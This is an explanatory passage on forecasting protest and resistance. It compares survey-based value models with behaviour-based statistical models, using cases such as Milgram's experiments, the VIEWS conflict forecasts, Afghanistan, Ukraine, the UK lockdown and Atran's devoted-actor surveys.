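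This is good evidence for the reply, but only 15 people took part in the most realistic version and 20 in the real one, so the study could easily have missed a difference of £2 or £3. The short description also seems to have offered a choice between spending the £20 and keeping it, whereas the real experiment let people compromise in every round. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because meeting the other person and feeling a shock affected the results even between versions with the same 20 rounds.

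A detailed written description may not be enough, since the students in New Haven and Amsterdam had one and still got the answer wrong. This is a problem for McFadden's suggestion that forecasters ask people about carefully described hypothetical situations. That method may work for new products but fail when an official is present.

### When the reply explains too much

The reply becomes unfalsifiable if forecasters can decide afterwards how strong each motive was. They can then say that a village protested because its values were stronger than its fear, or stayed quiet because its fear was stronger, so the model can't predict whether a village will protest.

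*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises a prominent theory of moral judgement for the same fault. According to the theory, a fast emotional process competes with slower reasoning. But the theory gives no independent way to tell when the emotional process is active, so researchers who don't get the result they predicted can say their experiment failed to activate it.

The Amsterdam experiment shows how easily someone could choose the wrong explanation for obedience, such as fear. Deference fits better, because participants could report the experimenter anonymously while he was out of the room. Doubt also fits better, because the research committee had not yet made its decision. The researchers measured neither deference nor doubt. They did measure six personality traits, including honesty, and how participants liked to divide rewards between themselves and others, but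 none of these distinguished the people who obeyed from those who refused or reported the experimenter. This result doesn't support value models, though only 35 people did not simply obey, so the experiment could have missed all but large differences.

To avoid the problem, a forecaster has to measure each motive separately and commit to a forecast before seeing the result. The different versions of Milgram's experiment show how this could work. Suppose people's reluctance to give shocks follows a bell curve, and a person obeys if the pressure to continue exceeds their reluctance. If 65% obey, the pressure is 0.39 standard deviations above the average reluctance. According to Scientific American, obedience fell to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to below 20% when two other people refused to continue. These are shifts of 0.64 and at least 1.23 standard deviations. If the two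 effects add, combining them would put the pressure at least 1.48 standard deviations below the average reluctance. The model therefore predicts that at most 7% of people would obey, and it would be wrong if 30% did.

A statistician could make the same forecast from the obedience rates alone, without referring to reluctance or pressure, so a correct forecast would not by itself be evidence for a value model. The forecaster would also have to measure reluctance separately, for example by letting people choose the shocks themselves, and show that the more reluctant people were the ones who later refused orders.

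Nobody can rehearse the loss of a cemetery, but the Río Indio offers a similar test because the burial ban at El Limón came months before the deadline for the other seven cemeteries. Before that deadline, a forecaster could ask the people who use those seven what the graves mean to them and whether they think the government has the right to close a cemetery. The forecaster could also ask what they think the police would do to protesters and what they would lose by spending a day away from their fields. The reaction at El Limón could be used to estimate how much each of these factors matters. The forecaster could then publish a forecast for each of the other cemeteries and compare the forecasts with what people do.

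## How well do statistical models predict unrest, and where do they fail?

Unrest across a country might be easier to forecast than one family's decision about a grave, because the randomness in individual choices tends to average out over a large group. The US government has paid for forecasts of unrest for decades, and one of the best known came from a task force funded by the CIA.

### Four facts about a country

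*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, genocides and sudden moves away from democracy. An episode began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year).

Because these events were rare, the researchers borrowed a method doctors use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each country where instability began with three stable countries from the same region, and compared data for all four from two years before the instability began. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with that of three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. This way, differences between regions or decades could not explain the result.

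"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" tested many variables and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were highest in partial democracies where rival blocs refused to compromise, at about 37 times those in full autocracies. Inequality, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil added nothing significant, and neural networks did little better than a simple regression.

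This model forecasts almost purely from behaviour. Discrimination probably causes grievances, but the model includes no measure of what citizens care about. It still classified about 82% of onsets and 82% of stable cases correctly. Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst would have predicted onsets from 1995 to 2004 by fitting the model to earlier data and flagging the riskiest fifth of countries each year.

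| Forecast | Instability began two years later | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The analyst would have caught 18 of 21 onsets, but only 7% of the flags would have been followed by instability. Always predicting stability would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the model, but would have missed every onset. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the model's usefulness. Instability was about 24 times as common in flagged country-years as in the others, which is a more informative comparison.

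The test was also a little too easy, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that included most of these onsets. Four of the onsets were not in that data, and the model flagged three of them. "Instability" is also broader than resistance, since it includes bloodless coups. The model produces one figure per country, so the Panama Canal Authority could not use it to compare villages.

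### Forecasting next week's protest

Infant mortality changes too slowly to show which week people will protest. EMBERS, a system funded by a US intelligence research agency, used tweets, news, blogs, food prices and exchange rates, which change faster. From November 2012 it forecast strikes, protests and other unrest in ten Latin American countries, and a separate organisation, MITRE, checked the forecasts. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) reports that the system outperformed methods based on base rates, and that it forecast the rise and fall in protests in Brazil in June 2013.

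These countries had hundreds of such events every month, so a forecaster could get many right by predicting the usual ones. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) therefore assessed rare and surprising events separately from regular ones, and described events the system missed.

EMBERS relies partly on statements of intention, such as tweets calling people to a square on Saturday, so it is not a clean example of forecasting from behaviour. If Triandis was right that intentions determine unfamiliar actions, such data should help predict a first protest. But people have usually decided to protest by the time they announce it, so the warning comes late.

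### Wars that continue

The leading public system is VIEWS, which Uppsala University runs with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Every month it forecasts armed conflict up to three years ahead for each country in the world. It makes the same monthly forecasts within Africa and the Middle East for squares of land about 55 km wide near the equator. According to PRIO, VIEWS uses data on past violence, social and economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions.

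Most of the models' predictive accuracy comes from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) compares versions of an earlier VIEWS model using average precision. To calculate this, a forecaster ranks places from highest to lowest predicted risk. At each place that had violence, the forecaster notes what share of the places ranked so far had it, then averages these shares. A random ranking scores about the base rate, and a perfect one scores 1.

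| What the model used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Baseline only | 0.049 |
| Baseline and conflict history | 0.225 |
| All themes, including politics and society | 0.245 |
| Combination of many models | 0.277 |

Conflict history accounts for about 90% of the improvement from the first row to the third. This figure somewhat overstates its importance, because poverty and bad government may have caused the earlier violence, in which case the conflict history already reflects them. Still, HydraNet, a model that uses only the places and times of past violence, had a higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence tested, according to *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025). Both models clearly beat a forecast of no change on most measures. The exception was the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities), on which the no-change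 forecast remained competitive.

Past violence predicts future violence well because wars tend to continue. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tested forecasts for August 2024 to July 2025, when Ukraine had 57,166 conflict deaths, Israel and Palestine 17,427, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 14,537 and Sudan 10,506. All of them were at war before the test began, so anyone who listed the existing wars would have got the top of the ranking right. *Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity* (2026) still used extrapolation to forecast conflict in 14 Middle Eastern countries in 2025 from each country's record since 2017. The typical error was about 5 for Jordan and 112 for Yemen, partly because Yemen has much more conflict.

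Forecasting change is much harder. In a VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries did worse than a model that always predicted no change. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) add that even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

For the next competition, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts, this time giving a probability for each possible number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues explain the change with two forecasts. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The other gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one. The averages are 1.2 and 0.6 deaths (Hegre and colleagues give 1.2 for both), but only the first forecast includes a risk of disaster.

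The teams had to beat several simple benchmarks, which the organisers call "conflictology". *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes a benchmark that forecasts every month of 2018 by drawing from the deaths recorded in the same place between November 2016 and October 2017. If a place had no deaths in those twelve months, this method assigns zero probability to an outbreak there.

### Accuracy that didn't last

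Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, checked how well the model built by Goldstone and colleagues predicted instability in different periods. The model was most accurate for 1995 to 2004, the years its creators had used to test it, and did relatively poorly in more recent years.

Some of this decline could be chance. The original test included only 21 onsets, and the 18 correct predictions are consistent with a long-run success rate from about 64% to 97%. But Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in predicting nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. That would mean responses had shifted, unless some unrecorded variable explains the change.

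The Arab uprisings of 2011 were only one reason for the decline, but they show a particular weakness in the models. The uprisings broke out in autocracies, although Goldstone and colleagues had found that full autocracies were among the safest regimes.

Nonviolent uprisings seem especially hard to forecast. Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, compared four explanations of when they begin:

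- people have serious grievances
- society is modernising
- opponents of the government have the resources to organise
- political conditions give them an opening

Researchers chose a short list of variables for each explanation and tested how well each list predicted cases not used to fit the model. Political opportunity predicted best, though grievances and resources also helped. This is weak evidence against value models, because the researchers inferred grievances from conditions in a country rather than asking people what they cared about.

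On new cases, the best models gave a randomly chosen case with an uprising a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one about 75% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. If the risk scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model this accurate that wrongly flags a fifth of the cases without uprisings will correctly flag just over half of the cases with them. The instability model wrongly flagged about the same share in its original test, and correctly flagged 86% of the onsets.

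Chenoweth and Ulfelder also combined the strongest variables from all four explanations to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012. The results were mixed and suggested that people's decisions and initiative may matter more than structural conditions.

### A crowd of a hundred

Randomness averages out only if people decide more or less independently, but in a protest they watch one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this can matter. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in.

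Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters first.

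The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by only 0.01, which is too little for any ordinary survey to detect. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

Knowing people's attitudes still helps. Suppose a forecaster knows how thresholds are distributed in a town, but not which 100 residents will be in the square on a given day. In one town, each person is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 99. In another, the range is 0 to 199, so about half of the people would never join a riot in a crowd of 100.

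| Outcome on a given day | Thresholds from 0 to 99 | Thresholds from 0 to 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody riots | 37% | 61% |
| More than half riot | 9% | Less than one in a million |
| Everyone riots | 3% | Practically never |

The forecaster can be almost certain that the second town will not have a mass riot. The forecaster knows that one is possible in the first town, but can't predict the day, even with perfect knowledge of how thresholds are distributed.

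Records of behaviour could also distinguish these towns, usually within a few weeks, because more than five people would riot on about 31% of days in the first and 4% in the second. But if the police prevent crowds from forming, there may be no such records, and the forecaster would have to learn people's attitudes some other way.

A person's threshold for joining a protest depends not only on their values but also on fear and on whether they think the protest can succeed, so two villagers who care equally about a cemetery may have very different thresholds. Expecting a larger crowd can also make people less likely to join, so a forecaster who assumes that crowds always attract more people can get the direction of the effect wrong. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to join a march. Those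 who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to go, perhaps because they thought the march could do without them.

### Discontent that people hide

Surveys and years of calm can both mislead, as the economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in eastern Europe. Kuran argued that people who fear punishment pretend to support a government they privately oppose, which he called preference falsification. As they grow more discontented, they need fewer other protesters before they will speak out. But nothing visible happens until someone needs few enough to start a cascade, in which each person who stops pretending makes it safer for others to do the same.

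This may be why a model that relies on past calm can do badly in autocracies. Goldstone and colleagues' four variables do not directly measure fear or discontent.

A value model has trouble here too. Kuran cites a survey, taken after the 1989 revolution, that asked East Germans whether they had expected it a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected it but not so fast, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. People usually overestimate in hindsight how predictable an event was, so the true share who expected it may have been even lower. An interviewer whom every East German trusted completely could have learned what each of them wanted. But East Germans did not know how many others felt the same way, so they couldn't have said what they would do once they found out.

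In Iran, too, people's beliefs about what was possible seem to have mattered. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) cites the sociologist Charles Kurzman's argument that "cognitive liberation" led Iranians to join the revolution even when objective conditions did not favour success.

A value model can reveal hidden grievances if people answer questions honestly, but it can't predict when those grievances will lead to an uprising. It can also indicate what people might rise up about, which matters to a planner choosing between several plans.

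Unlike someone forecasting revolutions, though, a planner knows what might trigger resistance and when. The Panamanian government knew when its burial ban would take effect, whereas nobody knew in 1988 what would set off protests in East Germany. The ban gave everyone in El Limón a reason to react at the same time. A planner therefore mainly needs to predict how many people will join in, and knowing what share of them never would helps a great deal.

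### Can text reveal a first protest?

Hidden discontent may appear in people's writing before it appears in protests. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh tested a version of this idea for armed conflict in *Reading Between the Lines* (2018). They sorted newspaper articles into topics by computer, then used changes in each topic's share of a country's coverage to predict when fighting would begin. These changes were particularly useful when risk was rising in countries that had been peaceful, where conflict history is least informative. In the recent VIEWS competition, one team combined conflict history with 15 news topics.

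News is less likely to help predict unrest where people hide their views most. A censored newspaper reports little discontent, and people who lie to an interviewer will probably be careful online too. A sudden change in what they dare to write could help predict a protest, but it may come only days before.

There is little direct evidence on whether modern language models would improve forecasts of a *first* protest. They can represent an argument about a cemetery much better than topic counts can, so they might detect a grievance that has no precedent in the data. But the VIEWS competition would not reveal such an improvement, because it scores forecasts of deaths in armed conflict and would count the villagers' vigil and march against the Río Indio reservoir as zero.

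## What happened to forecasts of resistance in Afghanistan, Ukraine and the first Covid lockdowns?

Models such as VIEWS forecast how many people will die in a war, but they are less useful for predicting whether a particular army or public will resist. The US government got this wrong twice within a year. In 2021 it expected the Afghan government's forces to hold out against the Taliban for months, and in 2022 it feared that Kyiv would fall within days of a Russian invasion. In 2020 some British officials worried that the public would soon tire of Covid restrictions, but most people obeyed the first lockdown. These mistakes are evidence against forecasting from behaviour or from values only if the forecasters used that method.

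### An army on paper

On 8 July 2021 President Biden said that the Afghan government had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban, and that a complete Taliban takeover was highly unlikely. According to press reports, American intelligence agencies had thought in June that the government could fall within six months of the US withdrawal, and by 11 August they thought Kabul could fall within 90 days. The Taliban entered the city on 15 August.

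Officials then blamed a lack of will to fight, meaning readiness to go on fighting despite the danger. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) quotes several of them. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said, "We can count the trucks and guns and the units", but added that no machine could measure a human heart. Biden said the United States had given Afghan forces every tool except the will to fight.

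This explanation is too simple. More than 60,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in the war, so it is hard to argue that the force never had any will to fight. Many of the 300,000 troops also existed only on the payroll, so that commanders could collect their wages. The Americans had withdrawn the contractors who kept Afghan aircraft flying. SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, concluded in 2022 that the American decision to withdraw was the most important cause of the collapse.

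A count of trucks and soldiers measures what an army could do if it fought. It uses neither the army's values nor its past behaviour, so Biden's mistake is not evidence against forecasting from either. The precedents were mixed. In 2014 the Iraqi army, which the United States had also built, fled from a much smaller Islamic State (ISIS) force. But the last Soviet-backed government in Kabul survived three years after Soviet troops left in 1989, and fell only after Soviet aid stopped. More recent behaviour was a better guide. Afghan garrisons had been surrendering since May, often under deals that local elders arranged, which is presumably why the intelligence agencies kept shortening their estimates.

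Surveys of attitudes would have badly misled anyone forecasting resistance to the Taliban. In the Asia Foundation's yearly poll of Afghans, 85% of respondents in 2019 said they had no sympathy for the Taliban, but disliking the Taliban is different from being willing to die for the government in Kabul. Soldiers also had to guess whether the next garrison would fight. Like the people in Granovetter's crowd, they had less reason to hold out with each surrender they heard about, even if their opinion of the Taliban never changed.

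### Two precedents in Ukraine

Six months later, many of the same American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated Ukrainian resistance. In early February 2022 Milley reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian planners were even more confident. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, had access to Ukrainian military data and concluded that Russia had planned to defeat Ukraine in about ten days and be ready to annex it by August.

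One reason to expect little resistance in 2022 was that Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 almost without fighting, and many of the Ukrainian servicemen stationed there had changed sides. But later in 2014 Ukrainians fought Russian-backed forces in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and they were still fighting there in 2022. The forecast depended on which case the forecaster thought was more like an attack on Kyiv. Crimea was a poor precedent because Ukraine's new government had been in office for only a few days when Russia moved in, and it gave the garrisons no order to fight.

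Russia's security service also had opinion polls. According to RUSI's analysts, these showed that Ukrainians were gloomy and distrusted their politicians, and Russian officials inferred that they would be passive. The polls may have been accurate, but the officials were wrong to assume that resistance depended on trust in the government, because people can despise their president and still defend their country.

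Other pollsters asked a more useful question. In December 2021 a third of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that they would resist a Russian invasion with weapons, and about half said they would resist in some way. These answers correctly suggested widespread resistance, but they were far too high as a forecast of how many people would fight. A third of Ukraine's adults is about ten million people. By the defence minister's count, about 100,000 people joined the Territorial Defence, a largely volunteer force, in the first ten days of the war. That is about 1% of the number the poll implied would take up arms, although many others joined the regular army, helped in other ways or were turned away.

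Russia abandoned its attack on Kyiv at the end of March. According to Atran, General Scott Berrier, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was "a bad assessment".

Berrier may have been too quick to attribute the whole error to misjudging the Ukrainians' will to fight. President Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, whereas Afghanistan's president fled on the day the Taliban arrived. Western countries supplied weapons and intelligence. The ground north of Kyiv is marshy, and the Ukrainians flooded part of it. Russia kept its plan secret from most of its troops, many of whom learned they were going to war only hours beforehand. RUSI's analysts thought that two brigades of Ukrainian artillery did more to stop the advance on Kyiv than the anti-tank missiles that got most of the publicity.

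Events in the south also suggest that the will to resist was not enough to keep the Russians out. Russian troops took the city of Kherson within a week. Residents then marched against them in large numbers, at great personal risk, so indifference was evidently not why the city fell. If the Russians had been as well prepared at Kyiv, it might have fallen too, and commentators might now say that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight.

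### The public that was supposed to get tired

On 9 March 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that if the government imposed restrictions too early, people would get fatigued and struggle to keep following them. The idea became known as behavioural fatigue. It implied that people's response to the same rule would change, from obeying it in March to disregarding it in May.

No British government had ever closed down the country for an epidemic, and the fatigue forecast does not seem to have come from asking people what they would put up with. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence. One witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that fear of fatigue was behind the initial delay. The witness traced that fear to a view that people handle risk and uncertainty badly, especially in a crisis, so officials can't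 reason with them and have to steer them instead. The forecast was therefore based on a theory of human psychology rather than on people's values or records of their behaviour.

It's hard to establish who was responsible for the theory of behavioural fatigue. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on political decision-making, describes a "lack of accountability" for the advice. The government had behavioural teams in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street as well as SPI-B, a committee of independent behavioural scientists, which it used too little. One of the chairs of the committee that modelled the epidemic said its links with SPI-B were "non-existent initially". A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had already criticised ministers for not using their behavioural advisers effectively. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, modellers and behavioural experts again worked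 separately.

The modellers still had to put a figure on compliance. Those at Imperial College, whose model influenced the government in mid-March, assumed that general social distancing would cut people's contacts by 25% at work and by 75% outside home, school and work. They also assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate at home.

Lockdown began on 23 March. That week, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine asked people how many others they had met the day before. The average across all settings was 2.8, 74% lower than the 10.8 found in a survey from the mid-2000s. People had therefore cut their contacts by at least as much as the model assumed, though the model did not assume a full lockdown and people may have under-reported their contacts.

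Compliance with the isolation rules was much lower. Surveys led by Louise Smith at King's College London found that only about 43% of people with symptoms followed them in full. Parents of dependent children and people who were short of money were less likely to do so. A model of people's values that ignored their practical constraints would have missed this, because many of those who went out presumably wanted to protect others but also had to earn a living or buy food.

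In 2021, Petherick and colleagues compared surveys from 14 countries and found that physical distancing declined moderately over the course of 2020, while mask-wearing increased. So fatigue with the more demanding rules was real, but it was slow and partial, and it was not a good reason to postpone restrictions by a week or two in March.

Whether the forecast caused the delay is disputed. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) criticise the report for treating behavioural fatigue as mistaken scientific advice without examining why anyone accepted it. According to Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, the report also gives other reasons for the delay: the experts did not know how widely the virus was spreading, and Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment. RNA News' *Chief medical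 officer for England and chief UK medical adviser* reports that Whitty regrets having mentioned fatigue, according to a statement by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the four British governments did "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, and thought that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary (BBC, *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*). The last two conclusions are partly forecasts of compliance, because they depend on the assumption that people would have responded about as well in mid-March, when far fewer had died.

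Griffin (2026), in *Irish public acting together more effective in halting spread of covid*, reports that the official evaluation of Ireland's Covid response was told in November 2026 that deterrents had a "really, really small" effect on behaviour, and that the public acting together did more to slow the virus. If that is right, and also holds for Britain, a planner who predicted compliance with lockdown from the size of the fines would have been looking at the wrong thing. That would favour a model that included people's concern for one another, though a record of how people had behaved in floods or wartime might have led to the same forecast.

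### Can anyone measure the will to fight?

In 2014, after ISIS had routed the Iraqi army, President Obama endorsed his intelligence director's view that will to fight is "an imponderable". Atran argues that researchers can measure will to fight in advance. His method, the devoted actor framework, is to look for people who combine a sacred value with identity fusion, the feeling that they and their group are the same thing.

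To measure fusion, researchers show people a small circle labelled "Me" and a large one that stands for the group, often with its flag on it. On a tablet, participants drag the small circle to show their relationship to the group. They count as fused only if they place it at the centre of the large one. A paper version offers several drawings with different amounts of overlap. According to Atran, people who choose complete overlap think and behave differently from everyone else, including those who choose the next closest drawing.

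Researchers test whether a value is sacred by offering people money, which is real in some studies, to go against it. For example, participants could earn money by anonymously writing "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and then burning it. Other studies also test whether people resist status rewards and pressure from family or friends. Some skip these tests and treat a value as sacred if a person is fused with the value itself, which they measure with the same circles.

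The framework predicts that the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects. In a regression,

willingness = *b*₀ + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*f* + *b*₃*sf*

where *s* is 1 if the person holds the value sacred, *f* is 1 if the person is fused with the group, and *b*₃ is positive. Willingness is an average of answers about what the person would do for the value or group, such as lose a job, go to jail, fight or die.

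Atran reports this pattern in four quite different places.

| People surveyed | Value | Share who were devoted actors |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, 2014 | Strict Islamic law | About one third |
| Residents of Gaza after 15 months of war, 2025 | Islamic law as the law of the land | About one fifth |
| Spaniards, 2014 | Democracy | 12%, and only after a reminder of terrorist threats |
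| Taiwanese likely to deal directly with an invasion, 2025 | Democracy | 49% |

In Morocco and Gaza, only people who were fused and also held the value sacred were more willing than unwilling to make sacrifices. In Spain, even these devoted actors were more unwilling than willing. Devoted actors' willingness to make sacrifices therefore varies by country, and a planner would be wrong to treat 12% of Spaniards as potential martyrs for democracy.

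Between 2015 and 2018 Atran's group also worked with fighters near the front in Iraq, including ISIS and the PKK, a secular Kurdish movement. The researchers had planned to have fighters rate each side's strength by adjusting the size and muscles of a human figure on a tablet. Some fighters threw the tablets down and said only spiritual strength mattered. The researchers then began measuring "spiritual formidability" as well, and found that it correlated more closely with willingness to sacrifice than physical strength did. When they later asked people in Gaza to rate both kinds of strength, respondents rated Palestinians far stronger spiritually than physically, but rated Israel, the United States and even Iran stronger physically than spiritually.

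### What the measurements predict

The main weakness of this research is that it mostly uses people's answers to predict their other answers. People who feel at one with their group say they would die for it. That finding is not trivial, but Milgram's forecasters and the students in Amsterdam also sounded sure about how people would behave.

In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) studied what happens in the brain when people say how willing they are to fight for their values. They interviewed 146 Pakistani men in and around Barcelona and found 45 who supported violent jihad and were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. Thirty of them agreed to have their brains scanned, all supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. When the men rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values, brain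 areas that earlier studies had linked to weighing pros and cons were less active than when they rated their willingness to do so for other values.

This is some evidence that the men were not merely posturing, but it does not show that they would fight. Their ratings for sacred values averaged 6.59 out of 7, so the scale could hardly distinguish men who would travel to Kashmir from those who would only talk about it in Barcelona. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary people, because Hamid and colleagues wanted to know how radicalised men think about different values rather than what makes them unusual.

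The researchers then told the men, falsely, that other Pakistanis in Barcelona were less willing to fight for these values. From the men's responses and brain activity, they concluded that it may be possible to make people more flexible about how they defend a sacred value. They connect this with research on former extremists, who rarely give up their beliefs but often stop acting on them. A forecaster could therefore measure a value correctly, see it stay the same for years, and still wrongly predict whether people will fight for it.

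Atran has better evidence from Iraq, where the researchers checked fighters' answers against casualties and time spent at the front. ISIS and PKK fighters ranked above the regular army and militias on both. But the comparison covers only a handful of groups, all already at war. Months of shared danger can also create a bond, and Atran lists shared hardship among the causes of devotion. To show that fusion predicts fighting, researchers would have to measure it in people who had not yet fought and then follow them.

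Atran's group has come close to forecasting resistance in Ukraine, where it ran surveys before and after the 2022 invasion. Atran reports that among Ukrainians fused with democracy and freedom, belief in their country's spiritual strength and trust in it help explain willingness to sacrifice. This finding describes how people's answers are related, but it is not a forecast that Ukraine would hold, which would have been very valuable just before the invasion.

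### Strong words and little resistance

Atran's examples of devotion include the Spartans at Thermopylae, the defenders of the Alamo and the last Ukrainian troops in the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol. People remember these cases because somebody fought to the end. Analysts who start with famous resisters and look for sacred values will nearly always find some. They also need to look for people who professed the same devotion and then gave in.

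Israeli settlers in Gaza are a good example because researchers had measured their commitment in advance. Just before the government removed the settlers in August 2005, the researchers who ran the 2007 experiments on peace deals asked them about the compensation it was actually offering. The settlers fiercely rejected it, and the offer increased their stated readiness to use violence against the government. Soldiers and police then removed about 8,000 settlers in roughly a week. Protesters barricaded themselves in synagogues and threw paint and caustic liquid, and two Israelis opposed to the withdrawal murdered eight Arabs elsewhere. But the settlers did not fight the army, and no settlers or soldiers died during the evacuation.

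The survey was right about the settlers' refusal to be bought but wrong, or at least badly misleading, about violence. One explanation is that many of the settlers also regarded the Israeli army as sacred, a second moral commitment that a survey about land would have missed.

Atran cites units of the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own army, which fought on through enormous losses, as a case of fusion and sacred values working together. The Allies expected Nazi guerrillas to continue the war after Germany surrendered in 1945, but they met very little resistance. Japan's government had been training civilians to fight invaders with bamboo spears, yet American troops occupied the country almost without violence after the emperor announced the surrender on the radio.

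The Japanese may have valued obeying the emperor more than fighting, but before his surrender broadcast, that obedience was a reason to expect them to fight to the death.

Atran's comparison of Britain and France in 1940 also relies on hindsight. He attributes France's surrender to low morale and political division, and Britain's resistance to national unity. In his favour, the British cabinet decided against negotiating before it knew how many troops would escape from Dunkirk, so it was not just responding to the evacuation's success. But Britain also had the English Channel, and nobody knows how long its unity would have lasted if Germany had invaded.

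### A forecast about Taiwan

Atran's survey in Taiwan avoids the problem of hindsight because no invasion has happened. In 2025 the researchers questioned 613 people across the island whom an invasion would directly involve, including military reservists, first responders, community leaders and transport workers. Their average age was 37, and 72% were men. Of those surveyed, 49% were devoted actors, meaning that their identity was fused with Taiwan and they held democracy sacred.

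If the 613 were a random sample of such people, the true share would probably be within about 4 percentage points of 49%. But nobody knows how many devoted actors would fight. Suppose 90% of them would resist an invasion, along with 20% of the others. Total resistance among these key people would then be 0.49 × 90% + 0.51 × 20%, or about 54%. If the figures were 40% and 5%, the total would be about 22%. The survey is equally consistent with both totals, but a Chinese or Taiwanese general would plan very differently for each.

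The share of devoted actors could also change once an invasion began. Atran says Taiwan was, until recently, one of the societies that lacked urgency despite a long-standing threat, and Spaniards became devoted actors only when researchers reminded them of terrorism. An attack might therefore create more devoted actors than a peacetime survey would find. It might also reduce their number, as in Afghanistan, if people saw their leaders leave and their neighbours give up.

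If the survey helped persuade China not to invade, the forecast's main test would never happen. Researchers could still test part of the forecast in peacetime by recording which of the 613 people turn up for reserve training, volunteer for civil defence or stay in their jobs during a military scare, and comparing the devoted actors with everyone else. They should also compare the survey with a forecast based only on each person's age, occupation and past attendance. If that simpler forecast were just as accurate, the circles would not have added much.

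## Which kind of model transfers better in controlled comparisons?

When people face simple choices, researchers can give several models the same data, change the conditions and check which model still predicts well. They have done this with lotteries, simulated cars and people moving blocks around a screen. They cannot rerun an event like the invasion of Ukraine to test whether another method would have forecast it better.

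### Pricing lottery tickets in 44 groups

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, used answers from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Each person had considered lottery tickets with two possible prizes and said what guaranteed payment would be as good as each one. The researchers fitted several models to one group's answers, then used them to predict another group's.

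Two of the models came from economics. Prospect theory assumes that people's enjoyment of money levels off as the sums grow, and that they misjudge probabilities. If a ticket pays *z*₁ with probability *p* and otherwise *z*₂, and both prizes are gains, its value is

*w*(*p*) *z*₁<sup>*α*</sup> + (1 − *w*(*p*)) *z*₂<sup>*α*</sup>, where *w*(*p*) = *δp*<sup>*γ*</sup> / (*δp*<sup>*γ*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*γ*</sup>)

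The exponent *α* describes how quickly enjoyment levels off, *δ* and *γ* describe how people distort the odds, and a fourth parameter covers losses. Expected utility theory is simpler because it assumes people take probabilities at face value, so *w*(*p*) = *p*. Both are value models in a limited sense, since they derive people's answers from what they want and how they perceive the odds.

The researchers compared them with two machine-learning methods that assume nothing about money or risk. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past lotteries into bins with yes-or-no questions, such as "is the larger prize above $20?", and predicts the average answer people gave for the lotteries in that bin.

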